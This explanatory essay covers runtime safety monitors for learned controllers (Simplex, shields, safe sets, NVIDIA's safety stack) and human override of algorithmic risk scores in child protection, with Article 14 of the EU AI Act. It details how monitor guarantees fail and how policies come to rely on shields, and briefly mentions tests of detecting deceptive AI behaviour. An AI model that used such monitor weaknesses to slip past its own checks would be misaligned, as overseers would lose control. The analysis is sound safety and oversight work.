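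The computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered the design. Its original purpose was to test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines, according to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. A high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a backup can do something simple, such as braking. A monitor switches control between them. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe this as separating capability from authority. The learned controller can be as capable as its designers can make it, but it controls the machine only while the monitor's conditions hold.

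A shield intervenes in individual actions and otherwise leaves the learned controller in charge. In the version that Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) tested in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, the shield removes unsafe actions from the policy's options at each step, and the policy chooses among the rest. Other filters change the action instead. If a learned driving policy outputs too much acceleration, such a filter reduces it just enough to be safe, whereas a Simplex monitor switches control of the car to the backup controller, which may brake hard.

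After a handover, the monitor also needs a rule for when to give control back. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) built a Simplex controller for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path along a pavement. They warn that switching rapidly between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each controller is stable on its own. Their monitor therefore keeps the backup in charge for a minimum time after each switch.

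### States from which the backup can still succeed

If a car is travelling at 72 km/h towards a wall 30 metres away and needs 40 metres to stop, braking can no longer prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to act while the backup can still succeed. The safe set contains every state from which the backup can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on.

For a car driving straight towards a fixed obstacle, the state is its speed *v* and its distance *d* from the obstacle. If the backup brakes with a constant deceleration *b*, the car stops after *v*²/(2*b*) metres, so the safe set is every state in which

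*v*²/(2*b*) ≤ *d*

Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), its brakes can decelerate it at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. The stopping distance is 40 metres. With 42.5 metres left, the learned driver proposes to hold its speed. That would leave 40.5 metres at the next check, which is enough to stop, so the monitor allows it.

If the driver had instead proposed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, the car would have reached 20.2 metres per second with 40.49 metres left. It would then have needed 40.8 metres to stop, so the monitor would have braked at once. In the actual case, the car holds its speed and has 40.5 metres left at the next check. Even holding that speed would now be unsafe, so the backup takes over and stops the car half a metre from the obstacle.

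Engineers can sometimes work out the safe set in advance, as in this example. For more complicated machines, the monitor can simulate the backup before each decision and check that it would succeed. This takes more computation, but nobody has to write down the boundary of the safe set.

### What the guarantee depends on

The machine starts in the safe set. If the learned controller's action would keep it there, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise the backup acts, and by the definition of the set, the backup can keep the machine there. The next state is therefore also in the safe set, and repeating the argument shows that the machine stays in the set at every later step.

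This argument holds however the learned controller chose its action. The monitor needs the proposed action, the machine's state and a model of how the machine moves, but not the controller's reasons. It would work just as well with a controller that chose at random, although the backup would then be in control much of the time. Like a plan validator, the monitor checks actions against stated rules.

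The guarantee holds only if the model of the machine is correct, the safety requirement covers the harm in question, the sensors are accurate, and the switch happens in time. In the braking example, small departures from three of these conditions lead to a crash.

| What is wrong when the monitor orders braking at an apparent 40.5 metres | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Stops 0.5 metres short |
| The road is wet and the brakes provide only 3 metres per second squared | Hits the obstacle at 45 km/h |
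| Braking starts half a second late | Hits the obstacle at 35 km/h |
| The obstacle is 5 metres closer than measured | Hits the obstacle at 24 km/h |

Designers can allow for such errors by adding a margin, but the monitor then interrupts more good driving. A monitor that always assumed a wet road would brake about 67 metres from the obstacle, even on a dry road where 40 metres would be enough. It would also interrupt a driver who was about to steer safely into another lane.

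Carr and colleagues prove that their shield's model needs to specify only which changes of state are possible, not how likely each one is. If the requirement is to avoid certain states, the model may also include changes that can't happen. The guarantee no longer holds if the model leaves out a change that can happen.

A mistaken safety requirement is harder to notice, because the monitor will enforce it perfectly. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, simulated one spacecraft docking with another. ("Run-time assurance" is a general name for monitors that step in during operation.) Their monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the craft approached. Their formula gives a limit of 0.24 metres per second at 20 metres, but their test counts any speed above 0.2 metres per second within 20 metres as a crash.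 A craft could therefore obey the limit and still be counted as crashing.

The monitor can switch to the backup in time only if both keep working when the learned controller is slow or has failed. Neural networks often run on hardware and software built for good average speed, so their outputs can arrive late. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions on the same computer but isolated them from each other. The backup can then take over if the network misses a deadline, and a cyber-attack on the network's software is less likely to reach the monitor.

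Even a proof about the backup may cover less than users expect. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) proved that their backup never increases one overall measure of the machine's distance from balance. The proof uses a simplified model, doesn't show that every angle stays within its limit, and holds only if the backup corrects the machine often enough. For a simulated drone moving in three dimensions, they deliberately set the corrections too far apart, so a disturbance could grow by about 19% with each correction. The learned policy never triggered the monitor in their tests, but if it had, the backup might not have saved the drone.

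If all the premises hold, the monitor prevents every instance of the specified harm, however poor the learned controller is. But, like any override, it doesn't improve the controller's judgement. The backup may also act safely but not as a good driver would, for example by stopping behind a parked lorry instead of finding a way past it.

### What protection does to learning

A monitor can also protect a machine while its controller is still learning by trial and error, but its interventions change what the controller learns from. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action, the backup replaces it, and the result is good. If the training data link that result to the policy's proposal, the policy gets credit for a dangerous action. Hamilton and colleagues' simplest method recorded interventions this way.

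Researchers trained 880 policies to balance a pendulum or to dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions, and tested them with the monitor on and off. Some policies received a small penalty during training whenever the monitor intervened. The table gives the average success rates for one learning algorithm and one type of monitor.

| Task | Penalty for interventions | Success with the monitor on | Success with it off |
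|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Policies trained with the monitor sometimes came to depend on it. In two-dimensional docking, turning the monitor off cut the success rate of policies trained without the penalty by more than half. The penalty made dependence less likely but did not always prevent it. Policies trained in the same way also differed depending on the random numbers used in training. Across all the experiments, the most reliable method was to train without a monitor and penalise unsafe states directly. This is reasonable in a simulator, where a crash does no damage, but not on a real spacecraft.

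Haroon and colleagues found that training with a monitor worked better than training without one. Their policies controlled a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a simplified drone, and earned rewards for stability and for waiting longer between corrections. Training without the monitor and its penalty reduced the average wait from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for the pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for the cart and from 0.281 to 0.222 for the drone. The cart and the drone also strayed much further from their targets.

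This comparison appears to involve policies trained without the monitor from the start, so it doesn't show what happens when a policy suddenly loses one. It also removed the penalty along with the override, but in a separate test the researchers replaced the override with an adjustable penalty based on the same prediction of danger. The resulting policies' waits were 21% to 52% shorter, and up to 35% of the drone's steps broke the safety rule. The override seems to have helped in a way that a penalty alone did not. Haroon and colleagues suggest that it let the policy commit to long intervals without having to guard against a crash.

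The difference between the two studies may come from their tasks. A policy rewarded for waiting as long as possible has to explore close to the point of losing control, where an override is especially useful.

### Taking the shield away gradually

Carr and colleagues tested the effect of removing a shield partway through training on six grid-based tasks, such as crossing a maze of traps or avoiding patrolling robots, in which the policy could see only part of its surroundings. For some policies, they removed the shield suddenly after 1,000 attempts. For others, they gradually lowered the probability of applying the shield from 1 to 0, so that the policy began to experience the consequences of its own unsafe choices while it still had some protection. The table gives the average number of safety violations across the six tasks, counting at most one per attempt.

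| Training method | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept on | 0 | 0 |

The policies that lost their shield suddenly had relied on it, but after learning they still committed only about half as many violations as policies that had never had one. Policies that lost their shield gradually committed far fewer violations than those that lost it suddenly. The comparison during learning is somewhat biased in their favour, since they had some protection for longer, but they showed the same advantage after learning.

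Gradually removing the shield still allowed a few violations, and it works by letting the policy make some dangerous choices. Carr and colleagues recommend removing a shield when it is stricter than necessary and a violation would be unfortunate rather than critical to safety. When a violation could kill someone, the obvious choice is to leave the shield on, and the policy's dependence on it matters less. That dependence would still be a problem if the shield's model were wrong, because the policy would have had little practice at avoiding the danger itself.

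A shield can also help a policy learn by letting it act for longer before it fails. In the maze, a random policy crashed after about 12 steps without a shield. With one, it reached the exit after about 47 steps on average, which gave it a success to learn from. The shield helped much less when the goal was harder to find. In a task where the policy had to evade a faster robot, a random policy reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one.

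### When the monitor has the same wrong picture

The braking example assumes that the monitor knows an obstacle is there. In a self-driving car, a neural network may detect the obstacles. If the network misses a parked car and the monitor relies on the same network, the monitor misses it too and approves driving into it. Zheng and colleagues make the same point about systems that turn a network's perception into a formal description of the scene. If the description leaves out a pedestrian, the reasoning that follows can be correct for the scene described but not for the real one.

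An earlier design called Perception Simplex gives the monitor its own way of finding obstacles. It uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a conventional program that looks for clusters of points. The program is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* are constants that depend on the sensor and the program. This minimum height increases with distance.

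Under this rule, if the program can guarantee detection only within 30 metres, a car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared must travel at no more than about 62 km/h, and any delay lowers that limit. The program also can't determine whether an obstacle is in the car's lane, so the car may brake for one that it would have passed safely.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the safety system use the lane markings that the learned system detects. The safety system then brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores those further away. Safety standards normally forbid a safety system to use unverified information. Bansal and colleagues argue that using the lane markings is acceptable if the lane detector neither feeds into the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it. They rule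 out anything that feeds into the obstacle detector, because one fault could then mislead both the learned system and its monitor.

They tested each design 10 times in a driving simulator. To imitate a missed obstacle, they replayed the learned driver's actions from a run on an empty road.

| Position of the missed obstacle | Result | Learned driver alone | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
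|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same lane | Runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Same lane | Routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next lane | Runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next lane | Routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |

Both safety systems prevented every collision in the first test, but the car then stood still behind the obstacle. In the second test, where the learned driver's actions would have worked, Perception Simplex spoiled 9 of the 10 runs and Synergistic Simplex spoiled 3. The researchers placed the obstacle where it was likely to cause unnecessary braking, so these rates don't apply to ordinary driving. The learned driver finished sooner partly because it exceeded the speed at which the safety system could guarantee a stop.

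Synergistic Simplex can also send the obstacle's location back to the learned system and request a new plan. The driver in the first simulator couldn't accept such requests, so the researchers tested this separately with another planner. That planner completed 29 of 39 routes past an obstacle in its lane, usually by changing lanes before the car had to brake. The backup still took over if no safe plan arrived.

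Using the lane markings introduces a risk. If the learned system misses a car ahead and also misplaces the lane boundary, the safety system may place the car in the next lane and fail to brake. Perception Simplex would brake in this case. Bansal and colleagues accept a higher risk when both parts fail, and leave that case outside their guarantee. If each fault has a 50% chance of spreading to whatever uses it, then by their formulas a double fault leads to an unsafe decision 75% of the time with no safety system, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex.

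How often double faults occur depends on how separate the two detectors are. Bansal and colleagues treat them as independent because neither uses the other's output, but in their test both belonged to a single learned driving model that processed the same camera and lidar data. A fault in any processing they share could cause errors in both at once. Because the safety system now uses the lane markings, such a fault could also affect the safety system, which the rule against shared inputs was meant to prevent.

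The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles don't move. It still holds when vehicles are moving away from the car, since that gives the car more room to stop, but it doesn't cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

### NVIDIA's learned driver and classical safety stack

NVIDIA's DRIVE AV, a commercial system developed with Mercedes-Benz for the new CLA car, has a similar division of labour. NVIDIA says a learned "end-to-end" system, which turns sensor data into driving decisions, does the core driving. A classical safety stack runs beside it and adds redundancy and guardrails. The car offers what the company calls enhanced level 2 driver assistance. At level 2, a human driver must supervise the system and be ready to take over.

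Nvidia executives have given different descriptions of how the car chooses between the two stacks. TechInformed's *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push* (2026) quotes the chief executive as saying that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to a simpler system when confidence is low. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, a vice president. In that account, the car compares the two stacks' paths and takes the safest and most comfortable one. Tariq said this was usually the learned system's path.

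These descriptions may refer to different parts of the same process, but the difference matters. A Simplex monitor switches to the backup when the car is about to leave the states from which the backup can save it. A monitor that switches when confidence is low could miss a case in which the learned driver is confidently wrong, unless it also checks the car's physical situation. The public descriptions don't cover how the evaluator measures confidence.

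They also leave open to what extent the two stacks could make the same errors. NVIDIA says the design provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. But RoboHorizon reports that the car has no lidar, so its safety stack can't rely on the kind of detection guarantee that Perception Simplex uses. If both stacks depend on the same cameras, glare or dirt could affect both.

It isn't even clear which learned model drives the car. TechInformed says that the car runs NVIDIA's Alpamayo model beside the classical stack, but Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Aligns Open Reasoning Models and DRIVE Hyperion* describes the Alpamayo models as large "teachers" that developers use to produce smaller models for the car.

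The CLA was Euro NCAP's best performer of 2025, in tests that include automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping. The award covers the whole car, including crash protection, so it doesn't show how much the safety stack contributed. NVIDIA gives no figures in its announcements about the CLA or on its product page for how often the classical stack takes over, or for how many of those interventions prevented a collision or interrupted driving that was already safe. The stack's fix rate and break rate therefore remain unknown.

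## Caseworkers overriding a risk score

Child-protection agencies that use a predictive model usually leave the final decision to caseworkers, because nobody can write a rule that states in advance when a child is at risk. Engineers can write such a rule for when a car is in danger, which is why a backup controller can take over from a learned driver. Caseworkers rely on judgement when they override the model, but they can draw on information that it never receives.

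### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, runs a telephone hotline for reports of suspected child abuse and neglect. For each report, called a referral, a call worker decides whether to "screen in" the referral, which starts an investigation, or to screen it out. The county can't investigate every referral, and in August 2016 it introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help workers choose.

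According to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), the tool contains two statistical models trained on the county's referrals from April 2010 to July 2014. One predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other whether someone will report the child again. Both use records about everyone linked to the referral, including demographics and past contact with child welfare, public benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health services. The tool converts each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and shows the worker the highest score across both models and all children in the referral.

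The score comes without an explanation. The worker also knows what the caller said and can look up the county's records directly. If any child's placement score is 18 or higher, the tool labels the referral a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still recommend screening it out, but a supervisor has to approve.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

A software fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. Database queries often returned zero for items that should have had other values, so the tool ignored parts of some families' histories. Most of the errors were small, and more scores were too low than too high. The fault lasted until February 2019, and call workers did not know about it (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022, *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*).

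De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova could compare the score each worker saw with one recalculated later from corrected inputs. This made the fault a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers create the difference under study. They used decisions up to December 2017 and excluded referrals that the law required the county to investigate. If workers had followed only the displayed score, referrals with the same displayed score would have been equally likely to be investigated, whatever their correct scores.

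| Referrals | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, all others | About 30% |
| Labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |

When the correct placement score was 18 or higher, workers screened in about the same share of referrals whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. Later decisions suggest they were right to investigate the underestimated cases. Among investigated referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and 15% of the others.

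The workers paid some attention to the tool. After its introduction, they screened in 71% of referrals with a correct placement score of at least 18, up from 58%, while the overall share they screened in stayed at about 45%.

### Weaknesses of the natural experiment

In a later analysis with almost the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that other information about the case partly predicted the size of the error, so the fault did not affect referrals at random. They also compared referrals with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation. Underestimated referrals had about 1.7 times the odds of leading to an investigation as correctly scored ones. The odds would have been equal if workers had only undone the error, so the difference suggests that the underestimated cases were riskier in ways that even the correct score missed.

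There is much less evidence about scores that were too high. The later analysis included only 41 referrals that the tool wrongly labelled mandatory. If the 57% in the table comes from a similar number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 72%, so the difference from 66% may be due to chance. The wrong label may have misled workers. Their odds of investigating these referrals were about 2.4 times those for similar referrals without the label, and the investigations were less likely to lead to services, though neither result met the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged justified overrides.

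In these studies, a score is "wrong" if it differs from what the same model would have produced with correct inputs. Even with correct inputs, the score could misstate the child's risk. For referrals that workers screened out, nobody knows what an investigation would have found, so the studies can't give a fix rate or a break rate.

The errors the fault caused were also unusually easy to correct, because the right inputs were still in the county's records. When a model makes a mistake with correct inputs, a worker needs information from somewhere else to correct it.

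### What the workers knew

Call workers did not know how the model weighed its inputs, but they had heard the allegation and could read the records that the tool had treated as zero. A worker who saw several earlier investigations in a family's file could treat the case as serious without knowing that the tool had missed them. Workers could therefore correct for the tool's errors without knowing how it reached a score, or even noticing that the score was wrong, as long as they gave enough weight to the other evidence.

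However, compensating for errors in individual cases did not lead workers to discover the fault. Until the county fixed it, the fault continued to affect new referrals, including any for which a worker lacked the time or information to compensate.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova wondered whether people who had never done the job without the tool would compensate as well. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 senior workers, who had done the job before the tool was introduced, with 16 junior workers, who had not, and 49 temporary workers. For otherwise similar referrals, each extra point on the score raised the chance of screening in by 0.8 percentage points for senior workers and 1.1 points for junior ones, so junior workers seem to have relied on the score slightly more.

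Junior and temporary workers compensated for scores that were too low as well as senior workers did. Among referrals without a mandatory label, those with underestimated scores were screened in more often than similar referrals with the same displayed score, by 13.8 percentage points for senior workers, 14.8 for junior workers and 14.0 for temporary workers. All three groups had access to the calls and records, which may have mattered more than experience of working without the tool.

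Workers adjusted much less for scores that were too high. Across all referrals, underestimation was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points and overestimation with a fall of about 4. Cheng and Chouldechova suggest that overestimates may be harder to spot, or that workers would rather investigate unnecessarily than miss a child in danger. The comparison did not account for the size of the errors, which could also explain some of the difference.

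### How caseworkers explain their disagreements

The Allegheny studies show what workers decided but not how they discussed the scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 referrals, some of which were scored by a similar tool. Teams were supposed to reach an initial view before looking at the score.

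The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider unexplained cuts on a child. In the other, a score of 20 prompted a team to alert colleagues who were already handling another referral about the same child. Both changes were towards more intervention. Overall, the researchers found no significant relationship between scores and decisions.

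When a score differed from their view, workers usually explained why the tool might be wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's history and couldn't take account of a recent divorce, a parent's new partner or help the family was already receiving. These limitations were real, because the tool did not use the current report. In one case, workers wanted an investigation because a child had been injured in a fight with their mother. One worker guessed that the score would have been 1 if the family had no earlier records.

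Other explanations were mistaken. Some workers thought the tool used parents' criminal records, which it did not. They often dismissed scores in the middle of the range as uninformative, and they ignored the percentages that showed what each score meant. They also never questioned a score that matched their own judgement.

A team that looks for faults only in scores it dislikes will find reasons to override good advice as well as bad. Like the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment, the workers could give plausible reasons that had not caused their decision. Eiermann and colleagues did not measure what happened to the children, so their study can't show whether the teams were right to stick to their decisions.

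### Whether scores and discretion improve outcomes

Better evidence on outcomes comes from *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in another Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The score predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. A computer randomly chose which households' scores the teams could see. Teams did not have to look at the score, but they recorded it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

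Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer later hospital admissions involving injury, a fall of 0.034 from an average of 0.166 per child. This result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). A combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was just significant (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

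Investigations shifted towards children with more signs of harm in their hospital records, although teams did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams some of the work of summarising a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and recent changes. The teams' notes provide some evidence for this.

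The Douglas County teams seemed to get much less from their scores. This may be because they looked at the score after forming a view, while the teams in the trial looked at it before their main discussion. But the studies also differed in what they measured, which workers they covered and how long the tools had been in use.

The trial shows the benefit of giving caseworkers a score, not the benefit of letting them override it. To measure the benefit of overriding, the researchers would have needed a group in which the score alone determined the decision, which was not legally or practically possible. They estimated that caseworkers with scores did better than the scores alone would have, but this estimate rests on calculations rather than a randomised comparison.

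A second randomised trial also found better outcomes. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later reports of maltreatment. These supervisors apparently followed high scores more closely than the Colorado teams did.

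Scores and human judgement may also correct each other's racial disparities. Fogliato and colleagues calculated that if Allegheny had chosen which referrals to investigate by score alone, it would have screened in 66% of those involving Black children and 51% of the others. Workers using the tool screened in 62% and 53%, a gap of 9 percentage points instead of 15. In Grimon and Mills's trial, teams without scores investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and access to the score largely removed the difference. That result is uncertain because the trial included only 170 Black children.

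### When people accept wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested for it in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, using OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. They selected questions on which the model had low confidence, because a human check should be most useful there. The questions covered areas including general knowledge, long texts and spotting deceptive behaviour.

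One group answered without help. A second group, of 46 people, saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. A third answered questions that the model had split into smaller parts. The table shows each group's accuracy on 122 questions, separated by whether the model's own answer was right.

| Help given | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
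| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions clearly helped when the model was right, but the improvement when it was wrong could easily be due to chance. People adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% when it was wrong.

The 61.0% figure slightly overstates how often they accepted a wrong answer. Of the suggestions they adopted when the model was wrong, 22.0% were still correct, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes right, so they adopted a wrong suggestion in about 48% of the cases where the model was wrong. People who rejected the suggestions were only a little more accurate, at 28.9%, so many of them probably did not know the answer either.

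If these people's answers had replaced the model's, unaided people would have corrected 19.3% of its errors and replaced 56.5% of its correct answers with wrong ones. For people shown the model's suggestions, those figures would have been 24.6% and 39.1%, giving an overall accuracy of 38.3%, barely above the model's 37.7%. Showing people the model's answers helped mostly because they replaced fewer of the correct ones.

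The participants were not experts in the subjects, and the low-confidence questions were hard for them. Allegheny's call workers, by contrast, were trained for their task and had relevant information that the score did not reflect. Xu and colleagues found some signs of similar complementary strengths. In one test of deceptive AI behaviour, people noticed attempts to extract personal information that the model missed, while the model detected suspicious links that people missed.

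But trained professionals with extra information can also make poor overrides. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could overrule an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did so, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most chose which recommendations to override no better than at random.

### Whether explanations help

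An explanation could help an overseer find a model's mistake or make the mistake more convincing. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's output whether or not it was correct. Xu and colleagues' experiment can't show which effect explanations have because everyone who saw the suggested answers also saw the explanations.

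Their analysis suggests that such help worked best when it made an answer easier to check, for example by giving people a specific claim to look for in a long text. When the task was tedious, people sometimes used a wrong suggestion as a shortcut. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that if the Allegheny tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, workers might have noticed the incorrect zeros. Or they might have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records, which would have made them less likely to correct the score. A list of inputs helps only if workers compare it with the records, and a fluent justification may give them nothing to compare.

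Another option is to warn caseworkers when the model is uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues argue that, under UK law, putting a yellow flag on uncertain predictions is preferable to hiding those predictions, but they say it is unclear whether the flags would improve decisions. Flags would also miss the model's confident errors. On the deception tests, GPT-5-mini's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from wrong ones.

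### What Article 14 asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act classes many systems used in hiring, lending and public benefits as high-risk. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or override the output and to stop the system safely. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

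Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone this to 2 December 2027 for systems used in listed areas such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover.

The Act doesn't apply to a county in Pennsylvania, but the Allegheny findings give the most support to the power to override. Workers could act on evidence the score had missed, at least when the score was too low. The possible effect of the mandatory label suggests that overriding should be easy, since even requiring a supervisor's approval may discourage justified overrides. The bail study is a warning that overrides can also make decisions worse.

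The findings also support trying to detect malfunctions, but they don't show that people handling individual cases will detect them. Allegheny's workers compensated for many wrong scores without discovering the fault behind them. Regularly recalculating a sample of scores from the original records would have been a more direct way to find it.

Xu and colleagues found that automation bias is a real problem, but they did not test whether making people aware of it helps. Wilson and Brekke's work on other biases gives some reason to doubt that it does, because people who know about a bias may still not know how much to correct for it. Interpreting a risk score correctly also seems to take more than basic training, since the Douglas County workers had three hours of it and still misunderstood what information their tool used. None of these studies tested the rule requiring two people to confirm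 a match, or a way to stop a system.

Allegheny's workers had information that the system lacked, and without it their power to override the score would probably have been much less useful. Article 14 does not explicitly require overseers to have such information.
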